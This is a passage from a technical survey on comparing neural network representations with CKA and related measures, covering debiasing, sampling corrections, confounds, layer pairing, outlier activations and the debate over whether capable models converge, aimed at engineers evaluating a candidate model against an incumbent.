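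Neurons in a trained layer are correlated, which makes the bias smaller. The same calculation then gives $D/(n+D)$, where $D$ is the participation ratio, or effective dimension.

| Comparison inputs | CKA of unrelated layers, $D = 768$ | CKA of unrelated layers, $D = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

If the two layers have different effective dimensions $D_1$ and $D_2$, the score is about $\sqrt{D_1 D_2 / ((n+D_1)(n+D_2))}$. This can mislead someone choosing between candidates of different widths. With 1,000 inputs and uncorrelated neurons, a 768-neuron layer in the current model would score 0.43 with an unrelated layer of the same width and 0.59 with an unrelated layer of 4,096 neurons.

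*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, and the formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. The paper also compared two image networks with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same images. Shuffling the recordings so that responses no longer matched images lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for one type of recording and not at all for the other.

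*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that ordinary CKA also went up when one of the representations contained random noise. This is probably because noise spreads the variance over more directions and so increases $D$.

### The debiased estimator

The remedy is to leave out the dot products of inputs with themselves. Let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, and let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the same matrices with zeros on the diagonal. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, give the standard corrected estimate of HSIC, the numerator of CKA, as

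$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}}{n-2}\right].$$

The first term adds up the products of matching entries, as ordinary CKA does, but only for pairs of different inputs. The other two terms do the centering. Ordinary centering won't do here because it subtracts averages that include the diagonal. Debiased CKA is

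$$\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)}}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1. The true CKA can't be negative, so a score slightly below zero is just sampling error.

The correction works well in the published checks. In the brain study, debiased CKA was zero for the random and shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly ordered recordings of one type. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons on 25,000 inputs and found a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs. By the formula above, ordinary CKA could have reached 0.08.

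An analyst can also replace the correction with null calibration, which involves shuffling the pairing of inputs many times and comparing the real score with the shuffled scores. Gröger and colleagues use this method to re-examine claims that models are converging, and they found in simulations that calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Null calibration also works for measures that have no debiased formula.

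Published CKA scores may come from either the ordinary or the debiased version. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* notes that papers kept using the ordinary version after 2019, when the debiased one was already available. The difference hardly matters with 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, but with a few hundred inputs a reader needs to know which version produced the score.

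Debiasing doesn't remove random error, so a debiased score from 100 inputs can still be far from the true value. Debiasing also assumes that the rows are independent, but tokens from the same sentence share a context that both networks can represent. Ten thousand tokens from 400 sentences therefore provide less information than 10,000 independent inputs. The estimator removes only the pairing of each token with itself, not the pairings between different tokens in the same sentence. It is safer to use one row per sentence, or to shuffle whole sentences in the null comparison.

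Error bars on the score also need care. *MiniWAM* (2026), which compares two feature-extracting networks, reports some debiased CKA results without intervals because a simple resampling interval was poorly centered. This is probably because resampling with replacement duplicates some inputs. The debiased estimator removes each input's dot product with itself, but the dot product between two copies of an input has the same value, so duplicates bring those terms back. Subsampling without replacement avoids the duplicates.

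### When the neurons are a sample too

In neuroscience, researchers can record only a small share of the neurons in a brain region, and this causes an error in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA then comes out too low. On average it is about

$$\mathrm{CKA} \times \sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a + \gamma_a - 1}} \times \sqrt{\frac{Q_b}{Q_b + \gamma_b - 1}},$$

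where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the effective dimensions of the full populations. With 200 neurons from each of two identical populations of effective dimension 300, the score is about 0.40 instead of 1.

Chun and colleagues derived an estimator that also leaves out the products of each neuron with itself. In simulations, it recovered the true value even with few neurons. A small bias remains because CKA divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased.

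An engineer comparing two finished networks usually has every neuron in both layers, so doesn't need this correction. It matters if storage limits force the engineer to keep only some of them. Keeping a random 100 of 768 neurons from two layers with an effective dimension of 50 would lower debiased CKA by roughly 30%.

Xiong and colleagues give an example in which the same score is either too low or too high, depending on whether the neurons are a sample. For two independent Gaussian tables they also get $p/(n+p)$, but they treat the columns as a sample from an infinite population of neurons. Over the whole population, any two inputs are equally dissimilar in both systems, so the two arrangements of inputs are identical and the true similarity is 1. In two trained networks, the $p$ columns are the entire layer and the true similarity is 0, so the score of 0.88 is much too high.

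They also prove that when the neurons are a sample, no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in every case. Suppose every neuron in one system responds to the inputs in pattern A, while each neuron in the other follows pattern A with probability $q$ and an unrelated pattern B otherwise. The true CKA is then $q/\sqrt{2q^2 - 2q + 1}$, which isn't a polynomial in $q$. But the average value of any estimator based on a fixed number of sampled neurons is a polynomial in $q$, so the two can't be equal over a whole range of $q$.

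As a more tractable alternative, Xiong and colleagues study the centered kernel distance (CKD), which skips the division:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \langle k,k \rangle + \langle h,h \rangle - 2\langle k,h \rangle.$$

Here $k$ and $h$ are the two systems' centered similarity functions, and $\langle k,h \rangle$ averages their product over pairs of inputs. This distance has an unbiased estimator. With $n$ inputs, $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ sampled neurons, and $\epsilon = 1/n + 1/Q_a + 1/Q_b$, its variance is at most a constant times $\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2$. The bound shrinks at the same rate however complex the inputs are, which is encouraging for comparing models on photographs or free text.

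The error in CKD followed this pattern in trained image networks, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while the error in CKA behaved much less regularly. For a fixed pair of complete layers, only the number of inputs, $n$, can vary. The typical error should fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. CKD has the drawback of depending on the overall scale of the activations. Doubling all of a candidate's activations would make it look different from the incumbent, even if nothing else had changed.

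Noise in the responses is a smaller concern for artificial networks than for brains, because most trained networks give the same activations every time they receive the same input. Dropout is an exception because it randomly silences neurons, so an analyst should switch it off before recording activations. Xiong and colleagues show that noise shared between neurons biases the estimate, and that presenting each input twice helps but adding inputs or neurons doesn't.

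### Noise in the training data

Noisy training data can make two networks differ even if they learn the same task by the same method. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, worked this out for two-layer linear networks trained on separate samples from the same source. Let $\alpha$ be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let SNR be the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

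$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}}.$$

With an SNR of 10, this is 0.91 at $\alpha = 2$ but only 0.50 at $\alpha = 1.1$. It falls to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly. Simulations of nonlinear networks, including classifiers trained on real data with noisy labels, showed a similar dip. Umar and Laio, using a neighbour-based measure instead of CKA, found that higher similarity didn't always go with lower error on new data.

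Two networks that differ only in random seed share their training data, so comparing them doesn't show differences due to sampling and label noise. For an engineer whose candidate was trained on newly collected data, two networks trained on separate halves of the training set would be a fairer reference, although each would be trained on less data.

### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, and the early layers of almost any network will give them similar activations. Two networks can therefore represent the same inputs as similar without having learned anything in common. If similarity between the raw inputs accounts for 90% of the sum of squared entries in each network's centered matrix of dot products, and the remaining parts are unrelated, the CKA between the networks is 0.9.

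Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed removing this shared part by regression. Let $K_0$ be the matrix of dot products between the raw inputs and $K$ the matrix for a layer. The adjusted matrix is

$$K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K \rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0 \rangle},$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits $K$. They do the same for the other network, remove any negative eigenvalues so that both matrices are valid kernels, and compute CKA as usual.

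In their main illustration, they compared the first layers of two ResNet-18 image networks randomized by adding large Gaussian noise to every weight. The pair's CKA score was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a copy of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After the adjustment, the randomized pair scored 0.43 and the other pair scored 0.72, which is the expected order.

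These four numbers come from 20 images and the ordinary CKA formula, so small-sample bias probably accounts for some of the 0.99. With 20 inputs and an effective dimension of 10, two unrelated layers would score 0.33. Cui and colleagues' larger tests are better evidence.

| Test | CKA | Adjusted CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs that score clearly above random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation with similarity between languages | −0.23 | 0.72 |
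| Rank correlation with similarity between image styles | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation with gaps in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

The first test compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, block by block, and checked whether each pair scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth of the eight blocks, adjusted CKA distinguished all 50 pairs from random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished none. In the last four blocks, neither version distinguished any. The adjustment assumes that input similarity simply adds to the network's contribution, which is less plausible in deep layers.

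The language test shows that comparing scores from different datasets can be misleading. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of a multilingual text model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then compared each copy with the original on text in the copy's own language. They expected the Russian copy to have changed more than the English one, but ordinary CKA was still high for Russian. They attribute this to the structure of the Russian text rather than to similarity between the two models.

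The last row of the table is the most relevant to adoption, and it shows a negligible improvement. Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and used the one with the best accuracy on corrupted images as the reference. They tested whether networks whose representations of ordinary test images differed more from the reference's also differed more from it in accuracy on corrupted images. The correlation was weak both before and after adjusting for input similarity. The adjustment makes CKA better at telling trained networks from random ones, but it hardly helps to predict how a candidate will perform out of distribution.

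The adjustment may not be necessary for comparing one incumbent with one candidate on a single dataset. Cui and colleagues expect ordinary and adjusted CKA to lead to similar conclusions when all the comparisons use data from the same domain.

### Inputs on which different features agree

Regression on raw input similarity removes only similarities visible in the raw inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, studied a less obvious problem, in which two networks use different features that happen to arrange the inputs in the same way. For example, if one system sorts objects by shape and another by shininess, RSA will give the two a high similarity score when objects with similar shapes are also similarly shiny.

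One test used two copies of VGG-16, a convolutional network. The first copy trained on normal CIFAR-10 images and learned to recognize the objects. The second trained on images with one added pixel whose position revealed the class, and it learned to rely on that pixel alone. It classified images perfectly with the pixel and performed at about chance without it.

Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that classes the first network represented as similar had pixels close together. On images with the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks, but on images without them it was low. When the distances between pixel positions didn't match the first network's arrangement of the classes, the score was much lower even on images with the pixels.

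They had to design the pixel positions for this purpose, and they used RSA, so the experiment doesn't show how often CKA gives misleading results in practice. They argue that natural datasets often have the necessary structure because their categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three. Two networks that each rely on a different one of these features could therefore both represent dogs as closer to cats than to ships.

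Adjusting for raw pixel similarity would probably not have exposed the second network, since a single pixel barely changes the similarity between two images. Comparing the networks on images without the pixel did expose it. Similarly, the BERT models could be compared on sentence pairs in which word overlap and entailment don't go together. Most MNLI examples are poorly suited to telling the two strategies apart, because the shortcut and the syntax lead to the same label.

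### Whether similarities hold on other datasets

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested how much the choice of dataset matters in practice. They used 64 pretrained vision models and 23 image datasets, including everyday photographs, textures, satellite images and medical scans. For each dataset, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models, usually at or near the last hidden layer. They correlated the scores of all 2,016 model pairs on one dataset with their scores on another.

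The correlation between similarity scores on two datasets averaged 0.756 across pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Two models that are more alike than most on one dataset will therefore usually be so on another, but at that average, the scores on one dataset account for only about 57% of the variance in the scores on the other. The scores themselves also shifted between datasets. They were fairly stable for model pairs with very high or very low average similarity and varied most for pairs in the middle, so a middling CKA on one dataset is weak evidence of what the CKA will be on another.

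The models' training objective had the greatest influence on consistency. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were the most consistent. Similarities among supervised classifiers were less consistent, and those between supervised classifiers and models trained on images with captions were the least consistent. Model size had only a modest effect, and architecture had little. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models trained on labels or captions organize their representations around the categories they learned, and that this organization may not suit images outside those categories.

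The study acknowledges that the effect of the training objective is hard to separate from that of the training data. For instance, only the models trained with captions had seen the very largest datasets. The study also covers only vision models, so it's unclear how far its ranking of objectives applies to text.

The similarity of two networks' representations on some datasets was a poor predictor of their similarity on almost all the others. This was especially true of close-up photographs of aircraft models and two sets of medical images. A hospital that compared its current network with a candidate on everyday photographs would learn relatively little about how similarly the two represent its scans.

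Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 diverse images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. That is a reasonable target for broad, varied data. A narrower dataset may well need fewer, since it contains fewer kinds of input. An engineer can check whether a sample size is large enough by drawing two separate samples of that size and seeing whether their scores agree.

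### Choosing inputs when deployment differs from the test set

Similarity measures don't need labels, which helps a company that has only a few thousand labelled test examples but millions of unlabelled customer requests. It can compare the incumbent and the candidate on a sample of those requests before labelling enough of them to measure accuracy.

One score for the whole sample can hide large differences within it. Suppose that half of the requests are in English and half in Polish, and that both networks separate the two languages along one direction that carries half of each layer's variance. Suppose also that within each language the networks share nothing, with the other half of the variance spread evenly over 50 directions. With many inputs, CKA for the whole sample is

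$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 50 \times 0.01^2} = 0.98.$$

The score is 0 within either language alone. An engineer should therefore compute a separate score for each kind of request that matters, even if the overall score is high.

Splitting the sample leaves fewer inputs per group, which makes debiasing more important. With 300 requests of a rare kind and an effective dimension of 50, ordinary CKA would be about 0.14 even for unrelated layers. Debiasing removes this bias on average, and shuffling the same 300 requests shows how much the score varies by chance. If a group has only 20 or 30 requests, it's better to label them and read the two models' answers.

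The reference scores from seed pairs need to come from the same inputs as the score being judged. A CKA of 0.8 on customer requests may be low if seed pairs score 0.95 on those requests, or high if they score 0.75. Seed-pair scores from the public test set can't serve as the reference, because scores change between datasets even when the networks stay the same.

A random sample of current requests may still contain few cases in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Engineers can write such cases themselves, as in the HANS dataset, or search the requests for them. The sample also leaves out whatever customers will send next year, so engineers can compare the models on several datasets that differ in plausible ways. If the score is well below the seed-pair level on one of them, that dataset is a good place to start labelling examples and testing the candidate's accuracy.

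## Comparisons across architectures and training methods

Seed pairs are a fair reference when the incumbent and the candidate share an architecture and a training recipe, but a candidate from an outside supplier often shares neither. To judge its similarity score, an engineer needs to know roughly how similar well-performing networks of different kinds usually are. Several surveys of trained networks provide evidence on this, though much of what they found depends on the architecture or the similarity measure.

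### Residual networks, width and block structure

Researchers often compute the CKA between every pair of layers in a network and draw the scores as a heatmap. Kornblith and colleagues did this in 2019 for residual networks (ResNets), image networks in which each block of layers adds its result to a running total. The heatmap showed a grid because activations recorded just after an addition resembled those after other additions more than those inside the blocks. This pattern reflects how the layers are connected more than anything the network has learned. An engineer who compares a layer inside a block with one after an addition may therefore get a low score simply because of where the two layers are in the network.

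Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different seeds became more similar as their layers got wider, but this trend can reverse in larger networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many widths and depths. In the large ones, they found a long run of layers, mostly in the later part of the network, that all had very high CKA with one another, which the researchers call a block structure. Across seeds, layers outside the block were somewhat similar, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. The block structure appeared when a network was large relative to its training data, and narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

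A single principal component is responsible. In these layers it explains most of the variance and passes from layer to layer almost unchanged, and removing it nearly eliminates the block structure from the heatmap. For example, suppose that the first component carries 90% of the variance in each of two layers, and that 50 other directions share the remaining 10% equally. If the two networks agree perfectly on those 50 directions but have unrelated first components, then

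$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{50 \times 0.002^2}{0.9^2 + 50 \times 0.002^2} = 0.0002.$$

If they agree only on the first component, CKA is 0.9998.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the dominant component to a small group of inputs that share a simple image statistic, such as background colour. The group and the statistic can vary between seeds, and they keep changing during training even after the block structure has formed. This explains why the layers match well within a network but badly between networks.

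A low score from such layers may well be harmless. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found that linear probes improved little from one layer of the block structure to the next, and that deleting some of these layers hardly affected test accuracy. Before relying on a score, an engineer should check how much of the variance the first principal component carries in each model. If it carries most of it, the score is worth recomputing without that component.

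Width and depth also affect outputs slightly. Nguyen and colleagues compared wide and deep ImageNet networks of similar overall accuracy and found statistically significant differences on 419 of the 1,000 classes. The wide networks were more accurate on structures and landscapes (74.9% against 74.6%) and the deep ones on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%), but few buyers would choose a model based on such small differences.

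### Recurrent networks that solve a task in the same way

The clearest evidence that a low score can be harmless comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating an internal state at each step. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 of these networks on each of three small tasks. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 seeds, and nearly all learned their task well. SVCCA distances clustered by architecture and by activation function, and CKA gave similar clusters.

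Maheswaranathan and colleagues then used the networks' fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged, to compare how they solved the tasks. In one task, a network had to remember the last nonzero value, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, and unstable fixed points that routed the state from one combination to another. Graphs of these fixed points and routes were very similar across all architectures and activation functions. Networks trained to produce sine waves also showed no grouping by architecture or activation function. In the third task, adding up one of two noisy signals, the fixed points grouped by activation function, but not strongly by architecture.

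In at least two of the tasks, SVCCA and CKA separated networks that had found much the same solution. In the third, SVCCA sometimes rated an untrained network and a trained one as more similar than two trained networks with different activation functions. A buyer who ranked candidates by that score could choose a network that can't do the task. These networks had at most 256 units, so the effect may be weaker in large models.

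### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared them with ResNets. The transformers' layers were fairly similar to one another from bottom to top, while the ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's layers, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's highest layers didn't resemble any ResNet layer.

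The amount of training data affects this correspondence. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) found that with little data, a transformer needed more layers to reach the representations of a given ResNet layer. Layers that match in one pair of models therefore may not match in another pair with the same two architectures.

The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, also affects representations. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained image networks for up to 4,000 epochs and compared each layer with itself at different times. A vision transformer's layers all changed at about the same time, while a ResNet's layers changed at different times. With the Adam optimizer, a ResNet's first layer eventually became more like its random starting state than like the same layer at the best earlier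 stopping point. This didn't happen with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A low similarity score between the first layers of an Adam-trained candidate and an SGD-trained incumbent may therefore come partly from the optimizer. The study of 64 vision models in the previous section found that the training objective also has an effect.

### Which layers to pair

When two networks differ in depth, the simplest rule is to pair layers at the same proportional depth, such as layer 6 of 12 with layer 12 of 24. This is reasonable within one family of designs. Nguyen and colleagues found that layers at the same proportional depth broadly matched in wide and deep ResNets without the block structure. The rule fails between a ResNet and a vision transformer, because halfway up the ResNet corresponds to about a quarter of the way up the transformer.

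Many researchers instead compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This favours deep networks. Gröger and colleagues show that if unrelated layers have scores with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the highest of $M$ scores averages at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. Two 12-layer networks have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the bound on the excess over $\mu$ is about 25% larger for the deeper two. In simulations with random layers, the highest CKA was systematically higher for networks of 128 layers than for networks of two.

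An engineer can avoid this problem by choosing the layer pairs in advance, or by using half of the comparison inputs to find the best-matching layers and the other half to score them. The full heatmap is still worth computing because it shows whether a high score is typical or occurs in only one pair by chance. Computing it is manageable even for large networks. Nguyen and colleagues avoided holding a whole dataset's activations in memory by computing the debiased HSIC terms on batches of 256 images and averaging each term over the batches before dividing. The result approaches the score for the whole dataset as the number of passes over the data grows.

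### Pooling positions and tokens

Each input produces activations at many positions, so an analyst must decide what counts as a row. For convolutional layers, the main choice is between one row per image and one row per position. A vision transformer offers another option, the class token, which is an extra position that collects information about the whole image. Gröger and colleagues used the class token for vision models and averaged over all tokens for language models.

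Other recent studies of language models selected tokens differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 models at the last token of the input. In most language models, a token's representation depends only on that token and those before it, so only the last token's representation is computed from the whole text. *LastOPD* (2026), a study of distillation, sampled token positions from 200 texts and used the same positions for every layer and model. Scores from these two methods aren't directly comparable.

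Using one row per token also causes a problem if the models split text differently. If one model reads "unhelpful" as one token and the other reads it as two, every later row is misaligned. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) reports this problem within a single model, where changes to the text also changed how the model split it, and cautions that the affected CKA values mix the effects of both changes. For models with different tokenizers, one row per sentence or document is safer.

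### A few very large activations

In many language models, a few activations are far larger than all the others. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition, under which an activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found such outliers in a few fixed neurons, mostly at the first token of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appeared in the outputs of early layers, persisted through the middle layers and faded towards the end.

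The size of the largest activations varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but found maximum values of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. In the middle layers of models with large activations, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance, while models without them needed hundreds of components. CKA between two models with large activations therefore depends almost entirely on one or two directions.

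*LastOPD* averaged the absolute activation of each neuron over all layers and tokens in five models. The largest average in each model was 32 to 83 times the median. If every other neuron in a layer of 4,096 were at the median, one such neuron would account for 20% to 63% of the layer's sum of squared activations. Two models of the same lineage shared 93% of their top neurons. If the candidate is fine-tuned from the incumbent, shared outliers could keep CKA high even if much else has changed.

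The effect of very large activations on CKA depends on how tokens are pooled. Centering removes a large activation if it is the same in every row. With one row per token, though, only a few rows have it, and those rows become distant outliers, which Davari and colleagues showed can control CKA. Averaging over tokens leaves a contribution that varies with sentence length. If the first token always contributes 8,000, it adds 400 to the average of a 20-token sentence and 200 to that of a 40-token sentence. The leading component then mostly reflects sentence length, and two models with such activations could have a CKA near 1 for that reason alone.

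One remedy is to leave out the first token before averaging, and another is to drop the neurons that cause the problem. *LastOPD* recomputed CKA without the top 1% of each model's neurons, and *How Perturbations Propagate* removed the five neurons with the highest variance. These neurons may be important to how the model works, so it's best to report the score both with and without them.

### Whether capable models converge

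In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. If good models all represent the world in much the same way, comparing them may be of little use. The best-known evidence for the hypothesis compares vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The better the language model, the more each caption's neighbours in its representation matched the paired image's neighbours in the vision model's. However, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues saw only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

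Gröger and colleagues objected that more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and that both can raise a score by chance. In the data they reanalysed, the ratio of neurons to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. At a ratio of 8, two layers of independent random numbers would have an ordinary CKA of about 0.89. Their null calibration corrects for width and depth together:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and take the maximum, $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$.
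2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, in the same way for all its layers, and find the maximum again. Repeat this, for instance 200 times.
3. Sort the 201 maxima, including the real one, and take the 191st as the threshold $\tau$. This is the 95% point.
4. Report
$$T_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\mathrm{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

A raw maximum of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score stays at 1. If the models are unrelated, the chance of a score above zero is at most 5%, provided that related inputs, such as tokens from one sentence, are shuffled as groups. For a single pair of layers chosen in advance, the steps are the same except that no maximum is taken.

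Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the distances between close inputs, showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the inputs are, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

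### Replies to the reanalysis

Neighbour overlap also has problems. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the set of image–caption pairs from 1,024 to as many as a million, the trend between overlap and language performance weakened.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied in September that the reanalysis had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, this measure links all the inputs into a tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that the two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also generally rose with model capability.

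You et al. then also required the two models to agree on the length of each shared link or the distance to each shared neighbour. They weighted each one by $\exp(-|\log r|/t)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the two normalized distances and $t$ sets the tolerance. At $t = 0.1$, a 10% mismatch cuts the weight to 0.39, and the local and global measures fell to 39% and 35% of their original scores. At $t = 0.01$, both fell below 6%. The trend with capability also flattened. They conclude that models converge on relationships at both scales but much less on distances.

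In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) questioned both results. A tree of this kind always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly repeats a local one. The other shared links were usually more numerous than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these links rises with model size.

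They also argued that calibration itself can remove a real CKA trend. Shuffled CKA is highest in layers with a large effective dimension, while the best real score may come from other layers. Suppose that a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has a best score of 0.34 and a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.18, so the order has reversed. Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changed with language-model size, on a scale from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise:

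| Language-model family | Trend in highest CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed layers (the middle or the last), calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. Debiased CKA trends also barely changed under calibration. The evidence is limited, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop for Pythia that didn't occur. Still, it gives reason to doubt that the reanalysis ruled out global convergence.

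Preprocessing can matter even more. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each row to length 1. After subtracting the average shuffled score, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Because clipping a few large numbers reverses the trend, the claim of convergence isn't yet a secure basis for any decision.

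The amount of agreement is also small. Using ten neighbours, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap between vision and language models of 0.091 on 256 images, which is less than one shared neighbour in ten, and 0.0085 on 16,384. Chance would give 0.039 and 0.0006, so the overlap grew relative to chance as the set grew. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in the raw figure at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer together and harder to match. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap was nearly stable.

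The language models in these image–caption comparisons date from 2022 and 2023, so the dispute has little bearing on current ones. It also mostly concerns models that take different kinds of input, whereas someone choosing a model usually compares two for the same job.

### Judging a candidate with a different design

If good models do converge, every serious candidate will have a high similarity score with the incumbent, and small differences between those scores won't help a buyer choose. The comparison could still reveal a candidate that scores well below the rest. If scores mainly depend on architecture, as they did for the recurrent networks, a candidate with a new design will have a low score even if it solves the task in the same way. Rejecting it for that reason would favour models built like the incumbent.

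In both cases, the buyer needs to know what scores are normal for the candidate's design. To find out, the buyer can compare the incumbent with several other good models of that design, using the same inputs, layers and pooling. Suppose three such models have CKAs of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58 with the incumbent. A candidate at 0.54 would be unremarkable, while one at 0.30 would deserve further testing. Three models are a small sample, but comparing the candidate's score with theirs is much better than using a fixed cutoff.

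Null calibration can't replace this comparison, because a calibrated score above zero shows only that two models have something in common. In a study by You and colleagues, all 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model passed that test for neighbour overlap, though no buyer would replace one with the other.

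## Correlation with behaviour across many models

Controlled tests show what a measure can detect, but not how often a low similarity score between two ordinary networks goes with a difference that users would notice. To find out, researchers collect many networks and check whether pairs that differ more internally also differ more in behaviour. They usually do, to some extent. The correlation is strong when the networks differ greatly, for instance when some are untrained, but much weaker among well-trained networks with similar test scores, which are the ones an adopter usually has to choose between.

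### The design and how to read its results

Ding and colleagues set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as random seed or layer depth.
2. Choose one of them as the reference, $A$.
3. For every other representation $B$, compute the distance $d(A,B)$ and the gap in behaviour $|f(A) - f(B)|$, where $f$ might be accuracy on some test.
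4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

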